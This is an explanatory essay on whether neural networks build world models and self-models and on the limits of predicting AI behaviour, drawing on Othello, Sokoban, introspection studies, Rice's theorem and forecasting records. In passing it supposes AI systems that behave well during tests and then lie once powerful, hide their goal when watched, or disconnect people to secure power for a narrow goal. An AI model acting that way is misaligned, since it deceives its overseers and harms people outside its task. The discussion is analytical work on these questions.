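The same contrast appeared in Othello. When the researchers forced unexpected moves on the network trained on random games, it still produced almost perfect games. A network trained on championship games, which cover far fewer positions, failed immediately. The board that Li and colleagues found is therefore real, but it may depend heavily on the variety of the random games.

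### Accurate orbits without the law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that learns to predict planets' positions also learns the law governing their motion. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Under Newton's law of gravity, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. If the network had learned this law, it should have needed only a little further training to predict the force.

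The model was not using Newton's law. The researchers trained it further to predict forces, then searched for the formula that best matched its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)). A comparison program given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

This comparison is a little unfair. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so a list of positions says very little about the mass, and even Newton couldn't have worked out the force from positions alone. But positions do give the distance, and three of the five formulas leave it out. The network seems to have learned how orbits usually look, much as Kepler described elliptical orbits before anyone could explain them.

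The same method gives a less favorable picture of networks trained on Othello. When the networks were trained further to reproduce the whole board, they often made mistakes, but the incorrect board had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. On new tasks, the networks tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. These results are compatible with the earlier probe experiments, because probes show what a network has calculated, while further training shows what it can readily use to learn a new task. A network might record the board accurately but use that record only for the task it was originally trained on.

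### A plan inside a model-free agent

A stronger result comes from a network that learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled 8×8 grid. One wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a model-free agent that had learned the game from rewards over 250 million moves. The agent ran its layers three times before each move, and each layer had a separate group of 32 activations for every square.

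The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if it ever did. Other probes predicted how the agent would next step onto the square. The probes were far more accurate with the agent's activations than with the raw picture of the board, and their predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before acting, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the decoded routes became more accurate. Some routes grew forward from a box, others grew back from a target, and some changed after reaching a dead end.

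To test whether the agent used these routes, the researchers built levels with a short way and a long way to finish. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares on the short path, and the weights for the correct direction to the start of the long path. The agent then walked the long way in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on which layer they altered. Random alterations of the same size had this effect in about 30% of levels. Alterations meant to make the agent push a box the long way round worked in 56% to 81% of levels, compared with 4% to 32% for random alterations.

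So training can give a network a search process as well as the results of earlier searches. This is close to the agent-like structure Garrabrant asked about, and the system's designers built no separate model or planner. The network also has a rudimentary self-model, since some of the decoded states are predictions of the agent's own steps. But the probes didn't test whether the agent represents its goal, and the network kept planning routes for boxes in levels from which the researchers had removed the agent.

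The network's design may have made planning easier to learn, because its activations matched the squares of the grid and it could repeat its calculations before moving. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a second kind of network and in an agent playing a simplified Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### How language models keep track of changes

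Language models learn from text on many subjects, so they might have learned a more general way to follow events. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* with short texts about seven numbered boxes. Each text lists what is in each box, describes changes such as putting a watch into Box 1 or removing a jar from Box 2, and ends with a question about what one box contains.

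In CodeLlama-13B, a fairly small open model from 2023, a probe reading the model's internal state at the end of the text identified which box a mentioned object was in less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. A probe that only had to detect whether the object was in the box under discussion was right almost 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model evidently gathered the facts about one box when the question arrived, rather than keeping a running inventory. The researchers found no sign that it went through the changes in order.

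The model used an even cruder method to remove objects, marking an object's name as removed regardless of which box it was in. A probe could also read the removal from the activations at the box number, but altering those activations had no effect, so the model was not using that information. The method works as long as each object appears only once, as in the standard test. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail in three other situations, and measured how often models failed to name the correct object.

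| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes an object from a box that never held it | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes hold the same kind of object and one is removed | 56% | 27% |
| An object is removed and then put into another box | 62% | 1% |

The predictions were right, although the larger model made the mistakes less often. In the first two situations, erasing the mark restored the missing object in 59% to 74% of the failures. These results are better evidence for a patchwork of rules than a low test score would be, because the researchers found the rule first and used it to predict where the model would fail.

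Some tests have had more encouraging results. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that even small models can outdo people at tracking where people and objects are in natural stories. Stories usually mention an object again after it has moved, so a model that gathers facts only when it needs them may do very well.

### Current models on longer sequences

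In November 2026, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* introduced StateBench, which tests how well language models track four kinds of change of increasing difficulty. Its problems use material such as variables in a computer program, but tins in a cupboard can illustrate how the four kinds differ.

| Kind of change | Example | What the answer depends on |
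|---|---|---|
| Set once | The blue tin holds tea, and this never changes | the first mention |
| Overwrite | Empty the blue tin and fill it with coffee | the latest mention |
| Count | Add three biscuits to the blue tin | every addition |
| Swap | Swap the contents of the blue and red tins | every swap that affects the tin |

Someone who misses one of 500 overwrites will probably still give the right answer, because a later one is likely to have replaced it. But missing one relevant swap will leave them with the wrong contents, even if they follow all the others. A system can therefore handle the first two kinds, but not the last two, by looking up one sentence.

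GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all did well at the first two kinds. Their accuracy at counting and swapping fell to chance once the text reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens, the short pieces of words that models read. Smaller open models, with 7 billion parameters, were at chance on swaps at every length. They also did much better on some wordings of a problem than on others, which would be odd if they converted every wording into the same model of the situation.

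Part of the difficulty comes from the design of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, however long its input. If a widely believed conjecture about computation is true, no transformer can follow an unlimited number of arbitrary swaps in a single pass. Recurrent networks, which update a stored state as they read, don't have this limit. In StateBench's own training experiments, small recurrent networks learned from sequences of up to 256 changes and then handled 64,000 perfectly, for every kind of change except swaps. Transformers failed on much shorter sequences, even with changes that are set once. But a transformer can avoid the limit by writing down intermediate steps, because each step becomes part of its next input.

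Failing to follow thousands of swaps doesn't prove that a system has no world model, since few people could do it in their heads either. But the failure does matter for programming. StateBench also examined ordinary Python functions and found that in a large share of them, a change to almost any intermediate step could alter the result.

### Notes, memory and rules that models recall but do not follow

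An agent that explores has a harder task, because it must work out the state of its world from partial observations. Potapov (2026), in *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents*, put language models in small mazes they couldn't see. The models had to use messages, such as a report that a wall was in the way, to find a key, a treasure chest and an exit. In some mazes, rivers carried them downstream and pits moved them to a location they weren't told.

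On the largest mazes tested, which measured only 5×4, GPT-5.5 succeeded in about 30% of attempts and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 40%. When the models first wrote notes about where they were and what they had explored, their success rates rose to 60% and 70%. These figures come from only a few runs. The models could have worked out everything in the notes from messages they already had, so the improvement suggests that they hadn't been doing so internally. Weaker models gained nothing from the notes.

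Notes can also go out of date. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) tests software that stores facts for a language model across many conversations, using 234 scenarios in which facts and decisions change. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best comparable memory system gave the current fact 20.5% of the time, while a system that recorded which facts had replaced others gave it 36.3% of the time. Adding the same kind of record to six existing memory systems raised accuracy by 32 to 67 percentage points, of which 15 to 32 came from the record's structure rather than the extra text.

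A model can have the right information and still not act on it. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) finds that the most common failure in long conversations is that a model breaks a rule it can recall. For example, an assistant might correctly repeat that a guest is allergic to nuts, then suggest a walnut cake. The rule is like an inert representation, in that the model has it but doesn't use it. Such failures may be at least partly fixable, since *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports that a few worked examples get models to use representations they had formed but weren't using.

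### What language models can report about themselves

Researchers have looked for self-models mainly by asking language models about themselves and checking the answers. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples that showed a tendency without naming it. Models trained on examples of always choosing the riskier of two options gave answers such as "bold" when asked to describe their attitude to risk. Models trained to write insecure code also reported that their code was insecure.

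So training on behaviour alone can shift how a model describes itself towards how it actually behaves. But the training may have made everything the model writes more reckless, including its descriptions of itself. Those descriptions would then be correct without depending on any internal record of how the model behaves. They might also describe a persona, the character the model displays.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried to rule out such shortcuts by planting states in models. To get the pattern for a concept such as text in capital letters, Lindsey recorded a model's activations on a prompt in capitals and subtracted its activations on an ordinary prompt. Lindsey then planted the concept by adding that pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. The model had been told that this might happen, and was asked whether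 it detected a planted thought and what the thought was about.

When a concept was planted at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named it about 20% of the time. They often reported the concept before they had written anything related to it, so in those cases they couldn't have inferred it from their own words. Lindsey says that the models usually fail, and that many of the other details they gave about their experience may have been made up.

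In another experiment, Lindsey put an irrelevant word, "bread", into Claude's reply and asked whether it had meant to write that. Claude normally answered that it was an accident. If Lindsey had also planted the concept of bread in its earlier activations, Claude accepted the word as intended. The answer evidently depended on a record of the model's earlier state as well as on the text. The experiment also shows that the model will still rely on this record when it is wrong.

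Other researchers have reproduced the basic effect in open models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model usually answered that it detected nothing, but planting a concept made "yes" more probable as its next word. When one of nine concepts was planted, the model's probabilities carried up to 1.66 bits of information about which one it was, about half of the 3.17 bits needed to identify it every time. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it has no such information.

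The main criticism, which the same paper cites, is that models may only be detecting that something is unusual. Models that report planted thoughts can't reliably distinguish them from similar disturbances to the text they read. A dashboard warning light also detects that something is unusual, without showing that the car has a model of itself. Naming the planted concept seems to require more than detection, though planting a pattern for "bread" also makes a model more likely to write "bread". Detecting a disturbance and favouring one word could therefore together produce many of the correct answers. For this reason, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) grades answers strictly and separates a report of a thought about something from a report of the thing itself.

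Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggests how reports like these might be possible. It describes a set of internal states, in the middle layers of a model, that the model can put into words. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of human consciousness, and *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) discusses how far the comparison holds. Such a workspace could hold thoughts unrelated to the self, such as a thought about bread, so finding one doesn't show that the system has a model of itself.

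Models' knowledge of their own abilities is also uneven. Upreti and colleagues summarise the MIRROR study, which tested sixteen models from eight laboratories. The models' stated confidence can be informative, but all of them failed to predict how well they would do on tasks that combined several skills. A robot with the same weakness might correctly judge that it can carry a tray and that it can climb stairs, but be wrong about whether it can carry a tray upstairs.

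### One coherent model or a patchwork of rules

On one reading of this evidence, a capable network builds a single model of its subject and uses it for every task. *From Tokens to States* takes this view of language models in general, and cites probes that read geographical locations and dates from the activations of Llama-2. The Othello and Sokoban experiments support this reading best, because altering one internal state changed many later choices, as would be expected if they all depended on a single model. On the opposing view, networks learn a collection of local rules, each good enough for the cases it meets in training. The orbit formulas, the removal marks and the taxi routes fit this view better.

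The variety of the training data explains much of the difference. The same kinds of network gave brittle results after training on efficient routes or expert games, and much sturdier ones after training on random walks or random games. This agrees with the theorem, which guarantees an accurate model only in agents that can handle a wide range of goals. A network can also be partly coherent, with reliable information about some transitions but not others. Lu and colleagues' certificates for single transitions are meant for such cases.

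Success at long tasks in 2026 favours the coherent reading, but mostly for whole agents. A long task almost never goes as expected, so an agent that had only brittle rules would soon fail, as the taxi network did after a detour. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player must discover. According to Potapov, agents built on language models can now solve much of it by writing small programs that simulate each game.

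Such a program is a world model in the strict sense because it predicts what each action will do, and it is also readable by people. But it is stored in a file, and the network itself may hold only part of the same information. LeCun's claim that language models lack world models is therefore more plausible for the network alone than for an agent that can write and run code. Potapov thinks external programs aren't enough for general intelligence. But the claim that general AI needs a world model doesn't depend on where the model is stored, because a file that an agent writes and consults is as much a part of the system as its activations.

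## What can and cannot be predicted in principle

People have argued from logic, the study of complex systems and the experience of losing to stronger chess players that nobody could predict what a generally capable system will do, even with complete access to its code. Most of these arguments contain a sound result, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the one people draw.

### Rice's theorem

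Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a library catalogue that says whether each book will get a sequel. One author looks up their own book and does the opposite, so the catalogue is wrong about at least that book. Likewise, a program can run a supposed halting predictor on itself, then loop forever if the answer is "stops" and stop if the answer is "loops".

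Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses this result to show that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will harm people. The same argument applies to a kitchen robot. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given robot program would ever drop a glass. To find out whether another program, T, ever stops, someone could write a robot program that holds a glass still while it runs T and lets go when T finishes. The robot would drop the glass if and only if T stops, so the checker's answer would also settle whether T stops. No program can do that for every T, so the checker can't exist.

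Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends this to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. The proof is short:

1. Take a program that never outputs anything, and suppose it lacks the property. (If it has the property, use the opposite property instead.)
2. Pick any program Q that has the property.
3. For any program T, write a new program that runs T, discards the result and then behaves exactly like Q.
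4. If T stops, the new program has the property. If T never stops, the new program never outputs anything, so it lacks the property.
5. A method that decided the property for every program would therefore decide whether T stops, which is impossible.

No program can correctly determine, for every other program, whether it does something as simple as adding one to a number. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives this example.

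Turing's result means that no procedure can correctly predict the behavior of every program. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't make all programs unpredictable. If a robot's program has no instruction that opens the gripper, for example, anyone can prove that it will never open the gripper. A checker can also be allowed to answer "don't know". If it is always right when it approves a program, an owner who runs only approved programs can rely on it despite Rice's theorem, although it will reject some harmless programs.

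Melo and colleagues draw the same lesson, and propose building AI from parts that already have proofs. They also suggest a filter, a second program that checks each output and replaces any bad one with a harmless default. The filter works only if the AI always finishes its calculation. A single pass through an ordinary neural network always finishes, because it takes a fixed number of operations. In principle, one could check such a network on every possible input, but even 10×10-pixel black-and-white images have about 10^30 versions, too many to check in practice.

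An agent usually runs its network in a loop until the job is done. The team's earlier preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), points out that this loop can remove the guarantee. It proposes a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps. The preprint acknowledges that the counter doesn't make the system safe, but only makes it possible in principle to find out whether it is.

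Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that restricted programs can help with superintelligence, because a superintelligence would be written in a language that can express any computation and would take the state of the world as input. The input is a real difficulty, but people can write programs in a general-purpose language and still prove things about them, as the proof of the seL4 operating-system kernel shows.

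### Systems that keep changing

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies to Melo and colleagues that considering only finite machines does not remove the problem. Exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, but the search may take too long to finish. Chess, for example, has roughly 10^44 positions, too many for any computer to work through. Boris Trakhtenbrot also proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether a logical statement holds in every finite structure, so no general method can certify safety across all possible finite machines. Checking a single robot does not require such a method, but Gumbau Mezquita argues that a system that rewrites itself might turn into any of those machines.

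Another theorem in the paper concerns rules for self-modification that sometimes turn a safe program into an unsafe one. Under some technical conditions, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the next rewrite under such a rule will leave the program's safety unchanged. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe, or staying unsafe, after a rewrite.

A system can have a lasting certificate even if its behaviour never stops changing, although Gumbau Mezquita concludes otherwise. For example, a robot might rewrite its route planner every night while a separate controller that it can't alter keeps it below half a metre per second. Its behaviour may never stop changing, but it provably never exceeds that speed. Gumbau Mezquita would count the fixed controller as a loss of generality, but the loss is small if the robot can still learn any chore that doesn't need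 speed.

### Processes without a shortcut

A forecaster can sometimes skip the intermediate steps. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) gives the example of a coin that turns over once a minute. If it starts on heads, it will show heads after 100 minutes, and a forecaster can work that out without imagining every turn. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argues that many processes have no such shortcut, so the only way to learn what they will do is to run them. He calls this computational irreducibility. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) argues that any sufficiently general AI will be irreducible and undecidable, and therefore unpredictable.

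A developer can predict what an AI system will do by running a copy of it with the same inputs and random seed before the original acts. This takes about as much computing as running the original. Getting the inputs is harder, because the developer would have to know in advance what the original will encounter, such as what a toddler will do in a household robot's kitchen. A simulation also covers only the period it is run for, so a robot that breaks no glasses in a thousand simulated days may still break one later.

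A system whose details are irreducible can still behave regularly on a larger scale. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld studied cellular automata, grids of cells that change step by step according to simple rules. They replaced blocks of cells with single cells that followed a new rule, and found that they could predict the large-scale behaviour of some irreducible systems while ignoring the small details. Similarly, an engineer can calculate the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules. Most questions people have about a robot are also about large-scale behaviour, such as whether the kitchen will be clean by eight. A process may not have a simple large-scale description, though, so forecasters have to look for one case by case.

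The experiment by Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues itself produced regular behavior. They staged ten debates on ethical questions between language models, with 1,029 comments in all. The commercial models seldom changed their views when a person tried to provoke them into doing so, and the tone of their comments consistently became more positive. Someone who had watched a few of the debates could have made a good guess about how the next one would go, though predicting the exact words would have been very hard.

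### Predicting a better player

The novelist Vernor Vinge never wrote a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence, but he once tried something similar. According to *Vingean uncertainty*, the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can't know exactly what such a character would think of without being able to think of it too.

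Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* generalizes this to the claim that, in any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. The argument is the same as for Deep Blue, that anyone who could predict all its moves could play as well as it did.

This is right about unaided people, and Arbital includes the condition "without machine aid". Anyone with a copy of the program can find its next move by running it. A reader commented that a person could in theory do all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper, though not in time to make even the first move. In a simple game such as noughts and crosses the principle doesn't apply, because an ordinary player can already find a best move.

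The argument also concerns predicting every move, and many moves are easy to guess. Suppose a club player can guess 39 of an engine's 40 moves in a game. Playing the other move badly could be enough to lose. A person may therefore predict most of what a much better player does without being nearly as good.

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) applies the same reasoning to superintelligence, defined as a system smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, they could make the same decisions and would be as smart as it is, which contradicts the definition. This proves at most that no unaided person can predict all of its decisions. It doesn't show how many they would miss, and some decisions would presumably still be predictable, such as a superintelligent cook turning off the gas before leaving the house.

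Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can beat chance, and that people may be able to predict an overall outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. He also collects arguments that some things stay predictable. Michael Nielsen, for example, suggests using the laws of physics to rule out possibilities, which works whatever the system's goals are. However intelligent a robot is, it can't get more energy out of its battery than the battery holds.

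Yampolskiy nevertheless concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible. This would follow if safety required predicting each action, but a limit on all the actions can be enough. For example, limiting a robot's speed protects a toddler even if nobody can predict where the robot will go next.

In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that nobody can know which behaviour a language model has learned, because any finite set of test results is consistent with endlessly many later behaviours. For example, a system that always tells the truth and one that tells the truth until it gains power, then lies, would give the same answers in every test before that moment.

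In that form the argument is too broad, since it applies equally to bridges and friends. It shows that tests alone can't provide certainty, but it doesn't rule out reasonable confidence. Arvan's stronger point is that a system with hidden aims, unlike a bridge, would have a reason to behave well during tests. That is a good reason to look for evidence inside the system too. But Arvan's own solution relies on policing and social incentives, as people use with each other, and these work only on systems that respond to incentives fairly predictably.

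### Predicting from beliefs and goals

People routinely predict the behaviour of minds they can't inspect. They treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this method the intentional stance. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold makes food scarce. This description helps people anticipate what bears may do as the climate changes, whether or not bears have any such belief.

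In Yudkowsky's example, a friend drives a visitor to the airport in a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict a single turn but is confident of arriving, because the friend wants to get there and knows the way. *Vingean uncertainty* shows that knowing a goal gives information that probabilities for single moves leave out. Suppose an observer estimates how likely Deep Blue is to make each possible move, and an imaginary program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. The observer is equally unsure of each program's next move but expects very different results. An unexpected move by Deep Blue is bad for its opponent because it probably exploits something the observer missed, while an unexpected move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

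Readers of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that this kind of prediction is nothing special. One pointed out that a thermostat set to 20°C lets you confidently predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will come on. The point is fair, and it supports the case for prediction, because the method needs a system that reliably corrects its course towards a target, and such a system need not have a self or a detailed world model.

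Muehlhauser used this reasoning in reply to Wang's view that an adaptive mind can't be guaranteed safe. Muehlhauser agreed that nobody could predict an advanced AI's exact behaviour, but argued that more knowledge and resources would make its success more certain. If a superintelligent machine's only final goal were to play through Super Mario Bros within 30 minutes, people could be pretty confident that it would.

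The forecast holds only if the goal is achievable and nobody equally capable stands in the way. If two equally strong engines play each other, knowing that both are trying to win barely helps predict which one will. The forecast also covers only what the goal mentions. A machine that has to finish Super Mario might play normally, exploit a bug or disconnect everyone else in the building to get a steadier power supply. Muehlhauser worried that people don't know how to give such a machine the goals they really have, so its success would have unintended consequences. Greater ability therefore makes it easier to predict that a system will reach its goal, but can make the side effects harder to predict because the system has more ways of getting there.

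### Forecasting with an extracted model

Planning turns a model and a goal into a policy. Richens and colleagues give a method for extracting a world model from an agent's choices. Someone who has used it and knows the agent's current goal can plan with the extracted model and expect the agent to act on a similar plan.

Suppose that, according to the extracted model, a drawer's left handle works 85% of the time and its right handle 70%, and the robot has to open the drawer with one pull. The forecast is that the robot will pull the left handle, with a 15% chance that the drawer stays shut. Someone who could safely ask the robot what it would do given any goal wouldn't need the model to predict its first move. The model is more useful for predicting what happens afterwards, or for situations too dangerous to stage.

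A forecast of what the robot will do can fail even if the model is accurate. If two handles work equally well, the robot could pull either. A job with ten such choices has 1,024 plans with the same chance of success, so the result is much easier to predict than which plan the robot will follow.

The robot may also plan badly. With a failure rate of 0.1, its chance of success must be at least 0.9 × 0.85, or about 77%, so it can't pull the right handle. But if the right handle worked 80% of the time, either choice would be good enough, and an observer couldn't predict the robot's choice from the failure rate alone. Errors in the extracted probabilities make close choices even harder to predict.

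The biggest difficulty in predicting a system is usually that nobody knows its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), argue that observers can't infer an agent's goals from its behaviour unless they already know something about how it plans. A robot that often breaks glasses might be trying to keep them whole but be clumsy, or it might be trying to break them and often succeed. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't solve the problem, because the true combination of goals and planning errors is probably not among the simplest that fit the behaviour. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) assumes that anyone who knew both how a person plans and what they do could work out what they want.

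Whether the robot breaks glasses because it is clumsy or because it is destructive, the forecast is the same as long as nothing changes. If someone fits a better gripper, a clumsy robot will break fewer glasses, but a destructive one may break more.

Bellot and colleagues work out how much an observer can predict about an AI's behaviour in a new setting from its behaviour in another. They assume that the AI chooses the best decision according to its world model, that the observer knows what the AI is trying to maximise, and that the world model correctly predicts the results of the AI's decisions in the original setting. They call an AI "weakly predictable" in a new setting if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and "strongly predictable" if the observer can rule out all but one.

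In one example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. Of all patients, 40% have a certain blood pressure. Treatment B helps all of these patients and A helps half of them, while each treatment helps a third of the rest. The AI then has to treat people who also take a second drug, which brings everyone to that blood pressure. The original data don't show how the other 60% will respond at that blood pressure. The AI's model might predict that B will now help 80% of patients and A 20%, or that A will help 80% and B 40%. Both models fit everything an observer has seen, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

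More relevant experience would change this. Suppose 90% of the original patients already had that level of blood pressure, and B helped 80% of them while A helped 30%. Even if B helped none of the remaining 10% and A helped all of them, B would help 72% of all patients and A 37%. The observer could then be sure that the AI would choose B.

Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can't rule out any decision if the AI has learned only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how. Forecasting is also harder when the AI plans imperfectly, because an observer can predict its choice only if one option is better by more than the smallest difference the AI reliably acts on. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI whose learned goal differs slightly from the intended one. In their example, the learned goal is met in at least 90% of the cases where the intended one is. The resulting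 limit narrows what the AI might prefer, but it can never rule out a treatment, whatever the data.

### One game of chess

A game between a top chess engine and a novice shows how much the answer depends on the question. Suppose their Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength, are 3,500 and 1,000. The Elo formula gives the weaker player an expected score of

1/(1 + 10^(2500/400))

or about one point in every 1.8 million games. Nobody has tested the formula at such a distance, and the novice's best hope is probably a power cut. But the result is as close to certain as forecasts get.

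The engine's next move may be much less certain. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who develops statistical tests for cheating at chess, estimates how likely a player is to choose each move, using the player's rating and the move's value compared with the alternatives. *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* explains that his model has almost no other information about chess, not even where the pieces are. Regan's main principle in *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine* is that matching a computer's move is much weaker evidence of cheating when one move clearly stands out than when many are nearly equal, because most good players would find the outstanding move anyway.

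A simple rule, not Regan's own formula, illustrates the difference. Suppose a player's chance of choosing a move falls tenfold for every pawn by which it is worse than the best move. If one move is best and 30 others are each three pawns worse, the player chooses the best move 97% of the time. If four others are only a tenth of a pawn worse and the rest are far worse, the player chooses the best move 24% of the time. An engine is far more sensitive to small differences than a person trying to guess its move. When the novice leaves a queen undefended, almost anyone can predict that the engine will take it. In a quiet position with five reasonable moves, a guess may be little better than chance, unless the forecaster has the same engine with the same settings.

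An engine's style is somewhere in between, and depends on its design. An ordinary engine assumes strong replies, so it has no reason to set traps that only a novice would fall into. Programmers have also built engines to beat people after starting a piece down. Such an engine will probably avoid even exchanges, which usually help the side with more pieces, and steer for complicated positions where a person is likely to go wrong. Someone who knows this can predict what kind of game it will be, but not the moves.

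### Whether an agent is easier to predict than a patchwork

In familiar conditions, a system of fixed rules can be easier to predict than an agent that plans. The first Roomba turned whenever its bumper hit something, and a *Sphex* wasp responds to the same stimulus with the same routine. An agent that plans might respond differently each time, because its best action depends on what else it has observed.

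In new conditions, the agent is usually easier to predict. If a street is closed, a driver with a map and a destination will take another route and still arrive, and a passenger who knows the destination can predict that. The taxi network that Vafa and colleagues studied had learned efficient routes but often failed after a single detour. Nobody could have predicted that failure from the destination. A forecaster who knows the rules a system actually uses can still do well. Tang and colleagues found the crude rule a language model used for removing objects, and correctly predicted three situations in which it would make mistakes. But each such rule takes work to find and covers only a small part of what the model does, whereas one goal helps to predict an agent's behaviour in many situations.

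This advantage is lost if the forecaster is wrong about the system's goal. Suppose a robot's owner thinks its goal is to keep the kitchen clean, but its goal is actually to keep the kitchen unused. On most days the two goals lead to the same behaviour. When the family plans a dinner party, a robot made of cleaning habits will probably just clean, while a capable planner may hide the pans to stop anyone cooking. A planner that can tell when people are watching could also hide its goal, as Arvan fears. A patchwork is less likely to do this in an organised way, although one of its rules could still make it behave differently during tests.

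The forum post *Forrest Landry on Jim Rutt show* argues that nobody should assume a general AI would act on one consistent set of preferences, because it would consist of many interacting parts and have more physical side effects than it could track. A commenter replies that a capable system with good aims would notice this danger and design itself to avoid it. The post is right that consistency needs evidence, but it goes too far in suggesting that control requires tracking every side effect. A thermostat can hold a room at 20°C without tracking air molecules.

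Real systems probably pursue steady aims in some situations and follow local habits in others. A forecaster then has to find out in which situations a system's goal no longer predicts what it does. For instance, a robot might reliably plan its way round a closed door but still try to put a cup down where the table was before someone moved it.

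## How well behaviour is predicted in practice

Developers can usually predict how well a new language model will do on average, but what it can do has often surprised them. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) described this contrast in the models of the time. A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls along a smooth curve as developers add data, computing power and parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Developers could therefore roughly predict a model's loss before training it. Some abilities appeared much more abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right, while a version with 13 billion got 8% and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%.

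Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than single days. The way answers are scored also explains part of the abruptness. Suppose a model's chance of getting each digit right in a three-digit answer rises from 20% to 43% and then to 93%. If its errors are independent, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 0.8% to 8% and then to 80%. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps come from all-or-nothing scores like this one.

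So someone who had measured single digits might have predicted the jump, but only if they had thought to test addition. People can ask a language model about anything, and they find uses its developers never tested. For example, the makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players soon found ways to make it discuss any topic they liked.

### How recent forecasts fared

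Most 2024 and 2025 forecasts of AI progress were too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with the expectations of various groups and with Todd's own forecasts.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
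| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an important open maths problem | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | hundreds solved by October 2026 |

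Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public were the furthest off. AI researchers did better. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

Todd's early forecasts were too low for two reasons. Progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last, so Todd often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also underrated small gains in low scores. Under steady exponential growth, a score takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, but the first rise looks small because it is only two points.

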